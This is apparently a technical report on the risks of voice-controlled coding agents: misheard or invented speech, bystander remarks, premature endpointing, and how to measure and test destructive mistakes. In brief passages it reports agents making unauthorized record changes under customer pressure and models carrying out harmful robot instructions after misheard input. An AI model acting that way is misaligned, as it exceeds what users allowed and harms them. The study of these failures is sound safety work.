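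Most of this text would be harmless. In *Calm-Whisper*, the model transcribed 55.2 percent of the recordings as "so". Other common inventions are subtitle phrases and acknowledgments. If the agent has just asked whether to delete something, an invented acknowledgment such as "okay" could look like permission.

Other recognizers also invent text, though apparently less often. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR produced text on 25.2 percent of noise-only files and FunASR on 29.3 percent. *HALAS* (2026) reports that human checkers found invented text in the output of all seven recent recognizers they tested on recorded company earnings calls.

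Some fixes that reduce invented speech also make the model miss more real speech. Zolkepli tested a version of Whisper trained on sounds without speech. It produced words for only 9.3 percent of such sounds, compared with 89.9 percent for large-v3, but it also recovered only 41.1 percent of short spoken phrases, compared with 69.8 percent. For an agent that deletes files, missing a spoken "except the invoices" can be as bad as inventing a sentence. Zolkepli got better results by also training on recordings of a voice speaking the phrases that Whisper tends to invent. The best of these models produced words for 2.4 percent of the empty-room recordings and recovered 82.7 percent of spoken phrases, but it still produced words for 47.8 percent of real recordings without a voice. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin,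 Popov and colleagues (2026) instead adjusted the encoder's internal values, which cut large-v3's rate of invented speech from 86.88 to 27.33 percent.

### Speech meant for someone else

An agent can transcribe speech perfectly and still be wrong to act on it if the words came from a colleague or a tutorial video, or if the user was talking to someone else. In *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers*, Latif, Sandu and colleagues (2026) argue that voice agents now recognize speech better than they decide whether to act on it. They cite an audio-native model that chose the right tool in 96 to 97 percent of control cases but stayed silent in only 1 percent of cases where a different speaker gave the same command.

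Zhang, Hu and Sun (2026), in *Do Audio LLMs Listen Before They Act?*, ran the original experiment on six models. They built 400 pairs of recordings with synthetic voices. In each pair, one voice set the scene, and then either the same voice or a second one gave a command. The correct response to a command in the second voice was silence. Step-Audio-R1.1, the model that Latif and colleagues cite, chose the right tool for 96 percent of commands in the first voice and 97 percent of commands given as text.

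The second voice also sounded farther away and followed a gap of 0.6 seconds, so the experiment doesn't isolate the change of speaker. Even with all three clues that the commands came from someone else, the model almost never ignored them. The other models did little better. Kimi-Audio ignored the largest share of the second voice's commands, at 14 percent, but it chose the right tool for only about half of the commands it should have followed.

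Zhang and colleagues also made recordings in which people spoke both to the assistant and to someone nearby. The best of the six models responded only to the sentence meant for the assistant in 41 percent of cases. In a third test, people talked to themselves, for example while planning or quoting someone, and used words that sounded like commands. The models correctly stayed silent in 1 to 69 percent of these recordings. Programmers often think aloud in this way, and an agent may take "I could just delete this folder and start again" as a decision when the speaker is only considering it.

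A cascade has an even harder task, because the language model receives no information about the voice or its distance. Latif and colleagues asked one audio model to judge whether a person was addressing the agent, first from the sound and then from a transcript. The agent acted on 7.9 percent of remarks meant for someone else when the model used the sound, and on 21.6 percent when it used the transcript.

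Latif and colleagues tested a design in which a separate step must approve each tool call. It combines estimates of who was speaking, whether they were addressing the agent and how much damage a mistake would do. On recordings from smart glasses, the design reduced the share of misdirected remarks that led to an action from 41 percent to between 7 and 10 percent. The agent still carried out 83 to 85 percent of valid requests, assuming users successfully answered its questions. The tests covered only fairly small, openly available models.

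Training can also help. After Zhang and colleagues trained a model on part of their data, it ignored 91.3 percent of commands from the second voice and still followed the first. However, they didn't test it on new voices. Its handling of people talking to themselves improved only from 50 to 52 percent, then to 60 percent after another round of training.

Bystanders can also change a request that the user did make. Ivry and colleagues cite tests in which voice assistants mistook another person's interjection for a correction by the user. If a programmer says "delete the beta folder" and a colleague asks "data?", the agent could replace "beta" with "data" even though the recognizer transcribed both words correctly.

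### Requests that the agent acts on too early

With push-to-talk, the user marks the end of a request by releasing a key, but a hands-free system has to detect it. The simplest method divides the audio into slices of a few hundredths of a second, labels each as speech or silence, and treats the request as finished once the silence has lasted for a set time $T$. A pause of $T or longer$ therefore splits a request in two, but increasing $T$ delays every response.

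Suppose a programmer says "delete staging", pauses for 0.8 seconds, and adds "no wait, just the staging logs". If the system sends a request after 0.5 seconds of silence, it sends "delete staging" 0.3 seconds before she starts speaking again. If it waits for one second of silence, it sends the whole request, but she has to wait a second after every request. Long pauses cause trouble in practice. When Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026) collected transcripts in 2023 for *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, they avoided Microsoft Azure's default model because it stopped early when people with aphasia paused.

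Some systems also use the meaning of the words to judge whether the speaker has finished, which Xu and colleagues call semantic endpointing. This can identify "delete the" as unfinished, but it doesn't help with "delete staging", which is already a complete request. Xu and colleagues also separate the end of speech from the decision to act on it. An agent that does this can list the contents of staging as soon as the speaker pauses, and wait longer before deleting anything.

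*Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how live voice systems handle hesitations and corrections. Twelve people recorded 100 requests in their own words, mostly with built-in microphones. The requests involved travel, banking, housing and online shopping. A system completed a request only if it called exactly the right simulated tools with the right arguments.

| System | Tool calls made before the user finished | Requests with a self-correction completed |
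|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime | 10.8% | 58.8% |
| Gemini Live 3.1 | 16.9% | 35.3% |
| Gemini Live 2.5 | 17.9% | 47.1% |
| Ultravox | 23.2% | 35.3% |
| Grok | 41.6% | 29.4% |
| Cascade (Whisper and GPT-4o) | not reported | 17.6% |

In one recording, the speaker changed a flight request from Rome to Milan and from June 1 to June 3. Gemini Live 3.1 called the search tool 2.27 seconds before the speaker finished, with Rome as the destination. The cascade called its first tool after the speaker had finished, but it also searched for Rome. According to Lin and colleagues, Whisper had finalized the first part of the transcript before the correction arrived, so the language model never received the change. An early call can still be correct, as when Ultravox called a tool 0.18 seconds before the end and used the right city.

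An agent that searches for the wrong city can correct the mistake by searching again, but it can't undo `rm -r staging` that way. The user may not know that the agent has acted. Gemini Live 3.1 gave no spoken reply to 22 of the 100 requests, though it had called tools in 86 percent of those cases.

The correction scores are based on few recordings. Lin and colleagues count 21 correction scenarios, but the scores match fractions of 17 (10 of 17 for GPT-Realtime and 3 of 17 for the cascade). If there were 17 recordings, each one changes a score by about six points. The test doesn't cover newer models such as OpenAI's GPT-Live-1.

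A turn-based model starts work only after the user's turn has ended, so it should avoid early tool calls. *A frontend-backend architecture for tool calls in full-duplex speech models* (2026) credits an earlier version of Ultravox with this advantage. However, a system that mistakes a pause for the end of the turn will still act too early.

Latif and colleagues propose a rule for how long to wait. Let $V_t$ be the expected value of the best decision the agent can make now, $x_{1:t}$ the audio so far, and $\lambda$ the cost of each second of delay. The agent should commit to a decision once

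$$\mathbb{E}[V_{t+\Delta t} \mid x_{1:t}] - V_t \le \lambda\,\Delta t$$

The left side is the expected benefit of listening for another $\Delta t$ seconds. It is large when a correction is likely and a wrong action would be harmful. In a simulation, Latif and colleagues tested a simpler rule that waits for the end of the request only before risky actions. Among risky requests that contained a correction, 38.6 percent led to a wrong action because of the correction when the agent acted immediately, compared with 2.4 percent under the rule. The rule increased the average delay by 0.44 seconds. The simulation relies on assumptions about how often and when people correct themselves, and the researchers haven't confirmed the result on recorded speech.

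### Tidying that removes a condition

Tidying a transcript can delete part of the request as well as hide recognition errors. nurguteszeug's *Wispr Flow* (2026), a blog review with a referral link to the product, describes dictation software that works in any text field, including a terminal, and removes filler words and abandoned half-sentences. The reviewer recommends it for long discussions with coding agents but still types quick shell commands.

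An unfinished phrase may be the only sign that a request has a condition. For example, a programmer might say, "Delete the old exports, except, um, what was it called, hang on." She knows one export must stay but can't remember its name. If the software removes the unfinished part, the agent receives "Delete the old exports." A capable model that received her full words would probably ask which export to keep.

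Tidying can also make a request safer. If the software handles the correction properly, it turns "delete staging, no wait, just the staging logs" into "delete the staging logs". The review has no figures on how often the software gets such cases right.

Turning off the tidying feature may not restore everything the user said, because recognizers also leave words out. Mei and colleagues found that most of the six commercial services they tested in 2023 removed fillers by default, and that Whisper sometimes removed repeated words. Amazon's service kept both fillers and word fragments. Language models can read a sentence containing "um", so an agent gains little from polished text. A developer who wants to show the user a tidy version can still send the agent the original transcript.

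### When dictated text becomes a command

Older dictation software had to distinguish words to type from commands to carry out. In July 2006, Microsoft demonstrated Windows Vista's speech recognition to financial analysts. The presenter dictated "Dear Mom", and Vista typed "Dear aunt". When he tried to correct the mistake, Vista typed his commands instead of carrying them out. This only added words to the letter, which ended up reading "Dear aunt, let's set so double the killer delete select all". A Microsoft engineer later blamed a fault in how Vista adjusted the microphone's volume.

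Dictation software can type an editing command instead of carrying it out, which is risky with a coding agent because any text in the prompt can lead to a shell command. Suppose a programmer dictates "rename the parser module", changes her mind about the wording, and says "delete that". Some dictation software would remove the last phrase. If hers types the words instead, the agent receives "rename the parser module delete that" and may delete the module.

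Spoken quotations cause a similar problem. "Add to the readme, run git clean to remove untracked files" is a request to add a sentence to the documentation. Without quotation marks in the transcript, the agent might also run `git clean -f`, which deletes files that Git has never recorded. Claude Code lets users combine speech and typing in one prompt, so the programmer can speak the request and type the quoted sentence.

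### What the controls for sending stop

Push-to-talk keeps out sound between requests, such as a colleague's remark or a video, and removes the need for automatic end detection. It probably also reduces invented text, because it cuts out silence. Zolkepli found invented text and runaway repetition in 54.7 percent of clips from an uncut collection of YouTube audio, compared with 0.41 percent in a collection of podcasts and YouTube audio that its makers had trimmed to the speech.

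Push-to-talk can still pick up background voices and remarks the user makes to someone else while holding the key. If she releases the key too early, after "delete everything in exports", the recording misses "except the invoices", and Claude Code sends the incomplete instruction when its `autoSubmit` setting is on.

In Claude Code's tap mode, the microphone stays on from the first tap until the second. If the user forgets the second tap, recording stops after 15 seconds of silence or two minutes in total, and by then it may have picked up part of a conversation. Anthropic says its extension for the VS Code editor then leaves the words unsent in the prompt box. It doesn't say whether the terminal version does the same, so anyone assessing the product would need to test it.

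Pressing Escape or Ctrl+C cancels a recording and restores the earlier prompt, which works against any kind of bad transcript if the user notices it in time. The same key press doesn't interrupt the agent's current work, so a user who wants to stop both has to press again.

The last control is Claude Code's minimum length for automatic sending, which is three words. Anthropic's stated purpose is to prevent an accidental tap from sending a stray word. The following invented examples show how the rule treats other transcripts:

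| Transcript | Words | Sent automatically? | What might have happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| so | 1 | No | The recognizer invented a word from noise |
| delete it | 2 | No | The user was talking about a calendar entry |
| delete it all | 3 | Yes | The same conversation, one word longer |
| thanks for watching | 3 | Yes | The recognizer invented a harmless phrase |
| okay, go ahead | 3 | Yes | The user answered a colleague while the agent was waiting for permission to delete files |
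| git reset hard | 3 | Yes | The user read a command aloud from a web page |

The rule would stop the most common invention in *Calm-Whisper*, the single word "so". But 8.5 percent of the inventions in that study were longer than five tokens, and many of these would pass. The figures are for Whisper. Claude Code's transcription service may behave differently, though it can report that it detected no speech.

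A transcript that is too short to send stays in the prompt. In hold mode, the next transcript goes in at the cursor, and `autoSubmit` sends the prompt when the user releases the key. If "delete it" is still there when the user says "run the tests again", the agent will presumably receive both. Tap mode avoids this because the first tap starts a recording only when the prompt is empty.

A developer could make automatic sending safer by checking the words in a transcript as well as counting them. For example, the software could leave any transcript containing "delete", "drop", "reset" or "discard" in the prompt until the user presses Enter. That would hold back "delete it all" but miss "get rid of the exports folder" and "okay, go ahead". Turning automatic sending off is safer on a computer with files that aren't backed up.

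## Measuring how often a recognition error changes the action

Before giving a voice-driven agent access to a shell, a team needs to know how many spoken requests will produce the wrong command. A recognizer's word error rate (WER) doesn't measure this directly, because it weights every word equally.

### From wrong words to wrong requests

Wang and colleagues measured a WER of 6.3 percent for Whisper large-v3 on spoken requests to a tool-using model. Treat this as the probability $p$ that any given word is wrong, which is a simplification because WER also counts inserted words. If errors are independent of each other, the probability of at least one error among $n$ words is

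$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each word has an independent 0.937 probability of being recognized correctly, the probability that a 20-word request contains at least one error is $1-0.937^{20}\approx 0.73$. If three of the 20 words are critical, meaning that an error in any of them could change the command, the probability that at least one of them is wrong is $1-0.937^{3}\approx 0.18$.

Real errors aren't independent, because a slammed door can spoil several neighboring words, and one misheard word can lead the recognizer to choose others that fit it. At this WER, a hundred 20-word requests contain 126 errors. Independent errors would affect about 73 of the requests, but errors in groups of four would affect only about 32. The share of requests with a wrong critical word would fall much less, from 18 to 16 percent, if the four errors landed at random within a request.

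Errors also cluster by speaker. Suppose nine programmers each have a WER of 4 percent and a tenth, whose accent the recognizer handles badly, has a WER of 27 percent. The average across all ten is 6.3 percent. If each request has three critical words, the recognizer gets at least one wrong in 12 percent of requests from each of the nine and 61 percent of requests from the tenth.

The error rate on critical words may also differ from the average. Folder and branch names are often rarer than the words around them, which makes them harder to recognize, while common verbs may be easier. If critical words are misrecognized twice as often as the average word, the 18 percent rises to 33 percent, and if they are misrecognized half as often, it falls to 9 percent.

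A wrong critical word doesn't always produce a wrong command, because the model may infer the intended meaning or ignore the word. Only an experiment can measure how often the error changes the command.

### Transcripts compared with correct text

To measure this, Wang and colleagues built a test called SpeechEvalX from 594 English requests in two public collections of spoken tool-use tasks. The right response was a single tool call in 540 cases and no call in the other 54. They gave a language model each request four times, once as correct text and once as a transcript from each of three recognizers, with the same instructions and tools every time. They counted an action as correct only if the tool and all its arguments were right, or if the model correctly made no call.

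| Input | WER | Correct actions | Correctly made no call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct text | – | 82.3% | 48 of 54 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 6.3% | 74.9% | 46 of 54 |
| SenseVoice-Small | 7.2% | 73.2% | 45 of 54 |
| Paraformer-large | 8.1% | 71.9% | 44 of 54 |

The model got about 18 percent of the actions wrong even with perfect text. Speech recognition therefore accounts only for the difference between the first row and the others, a net loss of 44 to 62 correct actions. A team that tested only spoken requests would see a failure rate of 25 to 28 percent and might attribute all of it to speech recognition.

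The recognizer with the lowest WER in this test also led to the most correct actions, so WER can help with a first choice between products, but it is less useful when scores are close. *Talking to Robots* (Pekarek-Rosin, Gachot et al., 2025) found that recognizers with similar scores on standard tests differed significantly in how well they performed for robots and how readily they hallucinated.

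### Changing one word at a time

When a transcript has several errors, it doesn't show which of them made the action wrong, so Wang and colleagues also made controlled edits to the correct text of 210 requests. In "Set the temperature to 22", for example, they could change "the" to "a" or "22" to "32". Both edits substitute one word and give the same WER, but only the second changes the temperature. Each request received one edit of every type in the table below.

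For each type, let $H$ be the number of actions that were right with the original text and wrong after the edit, and $R$ the number that were wrong before and right after. The net loss is

$$L=\frac{H-R}{210}$$

| Word changed | Newly wrong ($H$) | Newly right ($R$) | Net loss, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 58 | 4 | 25.7 | 20.0 to 31.9 |
| Number | 51 | 5 | 21.9 | 16.7 to 27.6 |
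| Name of a person, place or thing | 40 | 4 | 17.1 | 12.4 to 22.4 |
| Verb or phrase that selects the tool | 30 | 4 | 12.4 | 8.1 to 17.1 |
| Other value the tool needs | 24 | 4 | 9.5 | 5.7 to 13.8 |
| Function word | 8 | 2 | 2.9 | 0.5 to 5.7 |
| Other word | 5 | 2 | 1.4 | −0.5 to 3.8 |

In the 25 newly right cases, the model had misunderstood the correct text and happened to choose the right action after the edit. Subtracting these cases makes sense for average accuracy but less sense for deletions, because an accidental success on one request doesn't restore the files lost in another. The $H$ column is therefore the better guide for an agent that can run destructive commands. For negations, it amounts to 28 percent of the requests.

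Errors in verbs are measured as less harmful than errors in numbers or names, but that order may not hold in a shell. When an agent has only a few tools, a request with the wrong verb may still match only the intended one. A shell accepts both `git stash` and `git restore .`, so a wrong verb is more likely to match a valid command.

Wang and colleagues also classified the 216 newly wrong actions. In 103 of them, the model called the right tool with a wrong argument value. In 48 it left out an argument or structured the call incorrectly, in 42 it chose the wrong tool, and in 17 it acted when it should have done nothing or did nothing when it should have acted. The other six calls were malformed. For a coding agent, nearly all the dangerous mistakes would be wrong argument values, because the shell is a single tool and the whole command is its argument. A test that checks only which tool the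 agent chose would therefore accept `git restore .` as a correct response to "stash the changes".

The researchers then tried to predict which edits would cause a failure. They scored the predictions by the probability that a randomly chosen harmful edit ranks above a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. A prediction based on simple features, such as the share of words changed and the length of the request, scored 0.62. The score rose to 0.70 when they added two measures of how much the meaning had changed, to 0.73 when they added whether the edit touched a critical word, and to 0.78 when they added the type of word. Knowing that a number or a negation is wrong is therefore more useful than knowing how many words are wrong, although even the best prediction ranks many edits incorrectly.

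The three recognizers' real errors show a similar pattern. Negation errors were the rarest type, but transcripts with one led to a failed action most often, in 20 of 42 cases (48 percent). The figure was 34 percent for numbers, 29 percent for names, 26 percent for verbs and 9 percent for function words. These percentages don't isolate the effect of one word, because the same transcript can appear under several types. They probably cover only new failures, since 9 percent is well below the model's failure rate on correct text.

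The main model was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024. Llama-3.1-8B, another small model from that year, gave similar results, with a net loss of 23.3 points for negations and 19.0 for numbers. The speech was synthetic and the researchers chose the edits, so the table doesn't show how often a recognizer makes each error. No request needed more than one tool call. A coding agent usually runs several commands, which gives it more opportunities to act on a mistake but also a chance to notice it, since it might list a folder before deleting it.

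### Why studies of spoken tool use disagree

In *From Text to Voice*, Laskar, Fu and colleagues (2026) found a smaller effect with models that take in sound directly. They used synthetic voices to turn two written sets of tool-use tests into speech and kept the original answers, so they could give a model the same task as text and as audio. One set, Confetti, supplied 313 requests that each required a tool call. Speech lowered scores on these requests by 1.8 to 4.8 points, with the smallest drop for Qwen3-Omni and the largest for OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-1.5.

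When a model succeeded with the text but failed with the audio, it usually made the right kind of call with a wrong value, as in SpeechEvalX. Laskar and colleagues consider synthetic speech an optimistic stand-in for real calls, so the loss with human speakers is probably larger.

*SpeechGym* (Fan, Li et al., 2026) reports a much larger effect for Qwen3-Omni. The researchers had one copy of the model play a customer and another play an agent that could look up and change records in a simulated database. The tasks came from airlines, shops, telephone companies and banks. They ran each task once in speech and once in text.

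| Share affected | Speech | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the agent got a name, number or other value wrong | 32% | 2% |
| Tool errors | 42% | 26% |
| Runs in which the agent kept repeating a failed call | 29% | 18% |

Laskar and colleagues score single requests, while Fan and colleagues count a run if the agent misheard any value during a conversation of up to 50 steps. Small risks add up over that many steps. If an agent has a 4 percent chance of mishearing each value and the customer mentions ten, the chance of at least one mistake is $1-0.96^{10}$, or about 34 percent. A programmer who talks to an agent all day faces this accumulated risk, even if each request is fairly safe.

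Fan and colleagues also found that the agent sometimes made unauthorized changes when a customer was insistent. These failures resemble mishearing but have another cause. The researchers think the emotion in the voice put more pressure on the agent than a transcript would have, but they didn't measure how often the agent made such changes when given text. Anyone testing a voice-driven agent should therefore check the recording or transcript before attributing an unwanted change to a recognition error.

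Fan and colleagues also describe τ-Voice, an earlier test that uses the airline, shop and telephone tasks with commercial voice systems. Performance on it also dropped steeply from text to speech. A cascade completed 31 percent of the tasks, but the rest include failures of every kind, so this figure can't be used to estimate the damage from recognition errors alone.

Recognition errors can also weaken a model's refusals. According to AI Digest's *When Robots Mishear Us*, researchers simulated such errors in instructions from SafeAgentBench and POEX, two sets of safety tests for models that control robots. Some errors led the models to carry out harmful instructions. A coding agent might likewise refuse a clearly worded dangerous request and accept a distorted version, but the robot tests don't measure that.

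### Whether a capable model can work out what the speaker meant

Developers sometimes expect this problem to disappear as language models improve, because a strong model can guess what the speaker meant. Some evidence supports this. Havare and colleagues recovered part of the accuracy lost to transcription by having a language model clean up transcripts of spoken questions about code. In SpeechEvalX, even a small model avoided failure in 69 of the 104 transcripts that contained a wrong number, although it may sometimes have ignored the number instead of correcting it.

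Fan and colleagues provide the best evidence that training helps. They trained Qwen3-Omni on simulated spoken conversations and tested it on τ-Voice, which uses different voices and lower-quality audio. The share of tasks it completed rose from 24 to 53 percent, and it recovered from mishearings 62 percent of the time, up from 42 percent. Without being programmed to, it learned to ask callers to spell names, retry searches with a corrected spelling and look up a customer by a different detail.

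Those recoveries usually began with a sign of trouble. If an agent mishears an order number, the database probably finds no such order and returns an error. In the shell, `rm -rf data` deletes `data` without an error if it exists, even when the speaker said "beta". Fan and colleagues' training method also relies on error messages. It gives the model a small reward for each tool call that runs and a small penalty for each that fails. A wrong deletion that runs is therefore rewarded, and only the check at the end of the task can reveal the mistake.

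A model also can't recover information that is missing from its input. Suppose the members of a team say "stash the changes" nine times for every time they say "trash the changes". The recognizer turns 5 percent of the stash requests into "trash" and never makes the opposite mistake. Out of 1,000 requests, 100 really are for "trash" and another 45 are misheard stash requests. When the transcript contains "trash", the probability that the speaker said "stash" is

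$$P(\text{said stash}\mid\text{transcript has trash})=\frac{0.05\times 0.9}{0.05\times 0.9+1\times 0.1}\approx 0.31$$

An agent that always follows the transcript discards edits by mistake 45 times. An agent that always stashes the edits instead goes against the speaker's wishes 100 times, but those mistakes only leave unwanted edits in Git's storage. If the rest of the input is the same, even a perfect language model can't distinguish the 45 requests from the 100.

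The rest of the input often differs, and a stronger model can make better use of those differences. If the transcript names a folder that doesn't exist, for example, the agent can look for one with a similar name. But if `beta` and `data` both exist and nobody has mentioned either before, the agent can't tell which one the user said.

Stronger models' scores don't reliably drop less when the input changes from text to speech. In Laskar and colleagues' tests, GPT-Realtime-1.5 had the largest drop on Confetti but the best score on the other test set, which measures whether a model calls tools at the right time. Part of that drop may come from its high score with text, which left more room to fall.

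The evidence supports a limited version of the developers' claim. Models can often repair errors that leave a clue, such as an unknown name, a failed search or a conflict with an earlier remark, and better models will probably notice more of these clues. But if the mistaken transcript reads like an ordinary request, they can't repair it without asking the speaker or using the audio. It is still unclear how much today's larger coding models improve on these results, because Wang and colleagues tested models of 7 and 8 billion parameters and Fan and colleagues tested one of 30 billion.

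A company that claims its agent repairs recognition errors should report how often the agent succeeds on misrecognized requests. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) calls this measure ASR-Robust Goal Achievement. The overall success rate is not enough, because if the recognizer gets 5 percent of requests wrong, an agent that fails on all of them can still complete 95 percent of requests.

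### Tracing a real deletion to a misheard word

The results above come from tests, so they don't establish how often a voice-driven coding agent has deleted someone's work because of a misheard word, or whether this has happened at all. Public bug reports are a poor way to count such cases because a mishearing is hard to recognize afterward.

Suppose the programmer in the earlier example reports that the agent discarded her edits. Her chat history contains "trash the changes and switch to main". A maintainer who reads it will probably conclude that the agent did what she asked and close the report. If she insists that she said "stash", her memory is the only evidence against the transcript.

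A user who loses files after dictating a request may blame the recognizer even when the transcript was correct and the model chose a destructive command by itself. Agents that take typed instructions also delete files by mistake, so a deletion that follows a spoken request wasn't necessarily caused by a recognition error.

To find out whether a recognition error caused a loss, an investigator needs the audio, the exact text that the model received, the commands it ran and a copy of the files from before the commands ran. If the audio contains "stash" and the text contains "trash", the recognizer made an error. The investigator can then restore the copy and give the agent the corrected text. The error probably caused the loss if the agent now keeps the edits it discarded the first time, but if it discards them again, the model would have caused the loss anyway. The investigator needs to repeat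 the test several times because the same agent can respond differently to the same text.

Most teams won't want to keep recordings of everything their programmers say. As a compromise, they could hold the audio on the user's computer for a few days and save it permanently only if the user reports a problem. The period should be long enough for people to notice the loss, which may take a while when the project looks as clean as it did in the example.

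### Testing an agent in a throwaway repository

Latif and colleagues name acting on misheard content as a main risk of conversational voice agents, but the typical actions they list are bookings, messages, purchases and account changes. The studies described above didn't give the model a shell either. A team that wants to know what its own coding agent will delete needs to run its own test, which is easy to do on a disposable project.

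#### Preparing the project

The test project should contain every kind of work that a wrong command could destroy, including uncommitted edits, untracked files, ignored files (such as local settings), and unmerged branches. A few marker files outside the project will help detect commands that affect files beyond it, such as `rm -rf /build` in place of `rm -rf ./build`.

The project belongs in a container or virtual machine with no real passwords and no access to the team's servers or the host computer's files. If the agent needs a remote repository, a local one can stand in for it. A script should create everything so that each run starts from an identical copy.

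#### Matching the requests

Each test request needs at least three versions. For the earlier example, they could be:

- the correct text, "stash the changes and switch to main"
- the same text with a dangerous error, "trash the changes and switch to main"
- the same text with a harmless error, "stash the change and switch to main".

The last version shows whether the agent reacts to any small flaw in the text or only to the change in meaning. The dangerous errors can come from a ranked list of confusions, like the one for the invented shop. Some requests should also call for no change, such as "don't drop the test tables."

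The agent should run with the same model, instructions and permission settings that the programmers use. Wang and colleagues repeated 50 of their requests three times to check for variation, with the model set to choose its most likely output. A coding agent takes more steps and usually has more freedom, so 20 runs of each version would be a reasonable start.

#### Comparing what is left

Xu and colleagues point out that choosing a tool, running it and achieving the intended result are separate events. The test should therefore compare the files themselves rather than rely on the agent's report that it has finished or a list of its commands. Different commands can have the same effect, and a command that is harmless in one folder can be disastrous in another.

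Before each run, a script records a checksum (a short code computed from a file's contents) for every file. It also records each branch and the commit it points to. After the run, the script records all of these again and compares them with the state the correct command would have produced.

A simple comparison of visible files would miss the loss in the main example, because the project looks the same whether Git stashes the edits or discards them. The script must also check whether the edited version still exists anywhere. If the edited file is called `cart.py`, the following command prints the identifier that Git would give to its present contents, without saving them:

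`git hash-object cart.py`

After the run, `git cat-file -e` followed by that identifier succeeds if Git holds the edited version and fails otherwise. It succeeds after a stash but fails after `git restore .`, unless someone had staged or committed the edited version. The script should also search the remaining files for the same contents, because the agent may have left the edits in place or copied them to another folder.

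The outcomes then fall into four groups: the agent reaches the right state, reaches a wrong state without losing anything, loses something permanently, or stops to ask. The last group should be counted separately because the agent hasn't made an error but hasn't finished the task either. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* defines a related measure, Irreversible Action Safety, as the share of high-risk, irreversible actions that the agent took only after the user explicitly confirmed them.

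The results for one request might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Text given to the agent | Right state | Wrong state, nothing lost | Edits lost | Stopped to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "trash" for "stash" | 0 | 1 | 16 | 3 |
| "change" for "changes" | 19 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the agent loses something only with the dangerous error in 12 of 40 requests, and only with the correct text in one. McNemar's test, which Wang and colleagues also used, is based on only these 13 requests, because both versions of the other 27 had the same outcome. If the error made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.3 percent of the time.

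#### Adding the recognizer

The runs with edited text measure what the agent does after a particular error. To find out how often the error occurs, the team can use the recordings it made when ranking its confusions. Suppose the recognizer wrote "trash" for "stash" in 3 of 200 recordings. Since the agent lost the edits in 16 of 20 runs, the estimated rate of loss is

$$\frac{3}{200}\times\frac{16}{20}=0.012$$

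or 12 losses in every 1,000 requests to stash changes. The estimate assumes that users don't notice the error and stop the agent. With only three errors it is also rough, and the true rate could easily be half or twice as high.

Measuring the two steps separately saves a lot of work. If the team tested only complete spoken requests, it would have to run the agent 200 times to see three cases of this error. Processing a recording takes far fewer resources than running the agent, and the team can reuse the recordings.

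If the recognizer makes no errors in $n$ independent recordings, its true error rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at the 95 percent confidence level. Sixty recordings without an error are therefore compatible with an error rate of 5 percent, and showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000. Repeated recordings by the same person are not fully independent, so many recordings from a few volunteers can't replace recordings from a range of speakers.

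Typed test text also bypasses the parts of the product that tidy the transcript and decide when to send it. The team should therefore test the complete system with a smaller set of recordings, including some with pauses, corrections and background speech.

An audio-native agent has no transcript for the team to edit. The team can instead give it the same request as text and as a recording, as Laskar and colleagues did, and look for cases in which the agent runs a destructive command only when the request is spoken. Adding recorded office noise at several volumes will show how loud the noise is when these cases begin to appear.

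The team should rerun the recordings whenever the recognizer changes, and the typed versions whenever the model or its permissions change. A cloud service can replace its recognizer without any update on the user's computer, so it is sensible to rerun the recordings monthly even when nothing seems to have changed.

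## Deciding when the agent should ask before acting

Asking before every command would catch many misheard requests, but few programmers would put up with it. If the agent never asked, though, it would eventually delete something important. It can use a short calculation to decide which commands to ask about, but this requires the chance that it has the request right, which is hard to estimate.

### Weighing a question against a mistake

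Let $p$ be the probability that the agent has the user's intent right, $G$ the gain from the right action, $C$ the loss from the wrong one and $q$ the cost of asking. The last three can all be measured in seconds of the user's time. If the agent acts immediately, the expected result is

$$pG-(1-p)C$$

If it asks and the answer reliably settles the matter, it does the right thing every time, so the result is $G-q$. Asking is better when $G-q$ is the larger of the two, which simplifies to

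$$(1-p)(G+C)>q$$

The left side is the agent's expected loss from not asking. It includes $G$ because an agent that runs the wrong command also fails to run the intended one.

In the following invented cases, $p$ is 0.98, the right action saves the user 30 seconds, and a question costs her 5.

| What a mistake would do | $C$ | $(1-p)(G+C)$ | Decision | Acting needs $p$ above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
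| Re-run the tests | 60 s | 1.8 s | Act | 0.944 |
| Delete libraries that take five minutes to download again | 300 s | 6.6 s | Ask | 0.985 |
| Discard four hours of edits | 14,400 s | 289 s | Ask | 0.9997 |
| Destroy eight hours of work | 28,800 s | 577 s | Ask | 0.9998 |

With these values, asking is worthwhile when a mistake would waste more than 220 seconds. Rough estimates are enough in extreme cases. If eight hours of work are at risk, asking is better than acting immediately unless the question would take almost ten minutes.

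$C$ depends on the state of the machine. `git restore .` destroys nothing if the project has no unstaged edits, so the agent should run a harmless command such as `git status` before it decides whether to ask. Some losses, such as customers' files, are hard to measure in seconds, so a team can give them a value high enough that the agent always asks.

Latif and colleagues derive the same rule from an older one for classifiers, which decline to answer when they are too unsure. They then allow for questions that fail because the user mishears, answers vaguely or walks away. Let $r$ be the probability that a question settles the request, and $M$ the cost of leaving a genuine request undone. If the agent does nothing after a failed question, acting immediately is better when

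$$p\ge 1-\frac{(1-r)(G+M)+q}{G+C}$$

Suppose one question in five fails and $M$ is 30 seconds. The threshold for re-running the tests drops from 0.944 to 0.811, because a question is now more likely to waste the user's time. For the eight hours of work, it drops only from 0.9998 to 0.9994, so the agent should still ask.

This version leaves out the most dangerous kind of failure, in which the agent takes something for a "yes" and goes ahead with the wrong command. Let $f$ be the probability of that happening when the request was wrong. If the user always approves correct requests, asking is worthwhile when

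$$(1-p)(1-f)(G+C)>q$$

With $f=0.1$ and eight hours at stake, the left side is 519 seconds, which still favors asking. But false approvals would waste an average of 58 seconds per request, more than ten times as long as the question takes. For destructive commands, a question that takes a few seconds longer is worth asking if it gets a more reliable answer.

### Where an estimate of $p$ could come from

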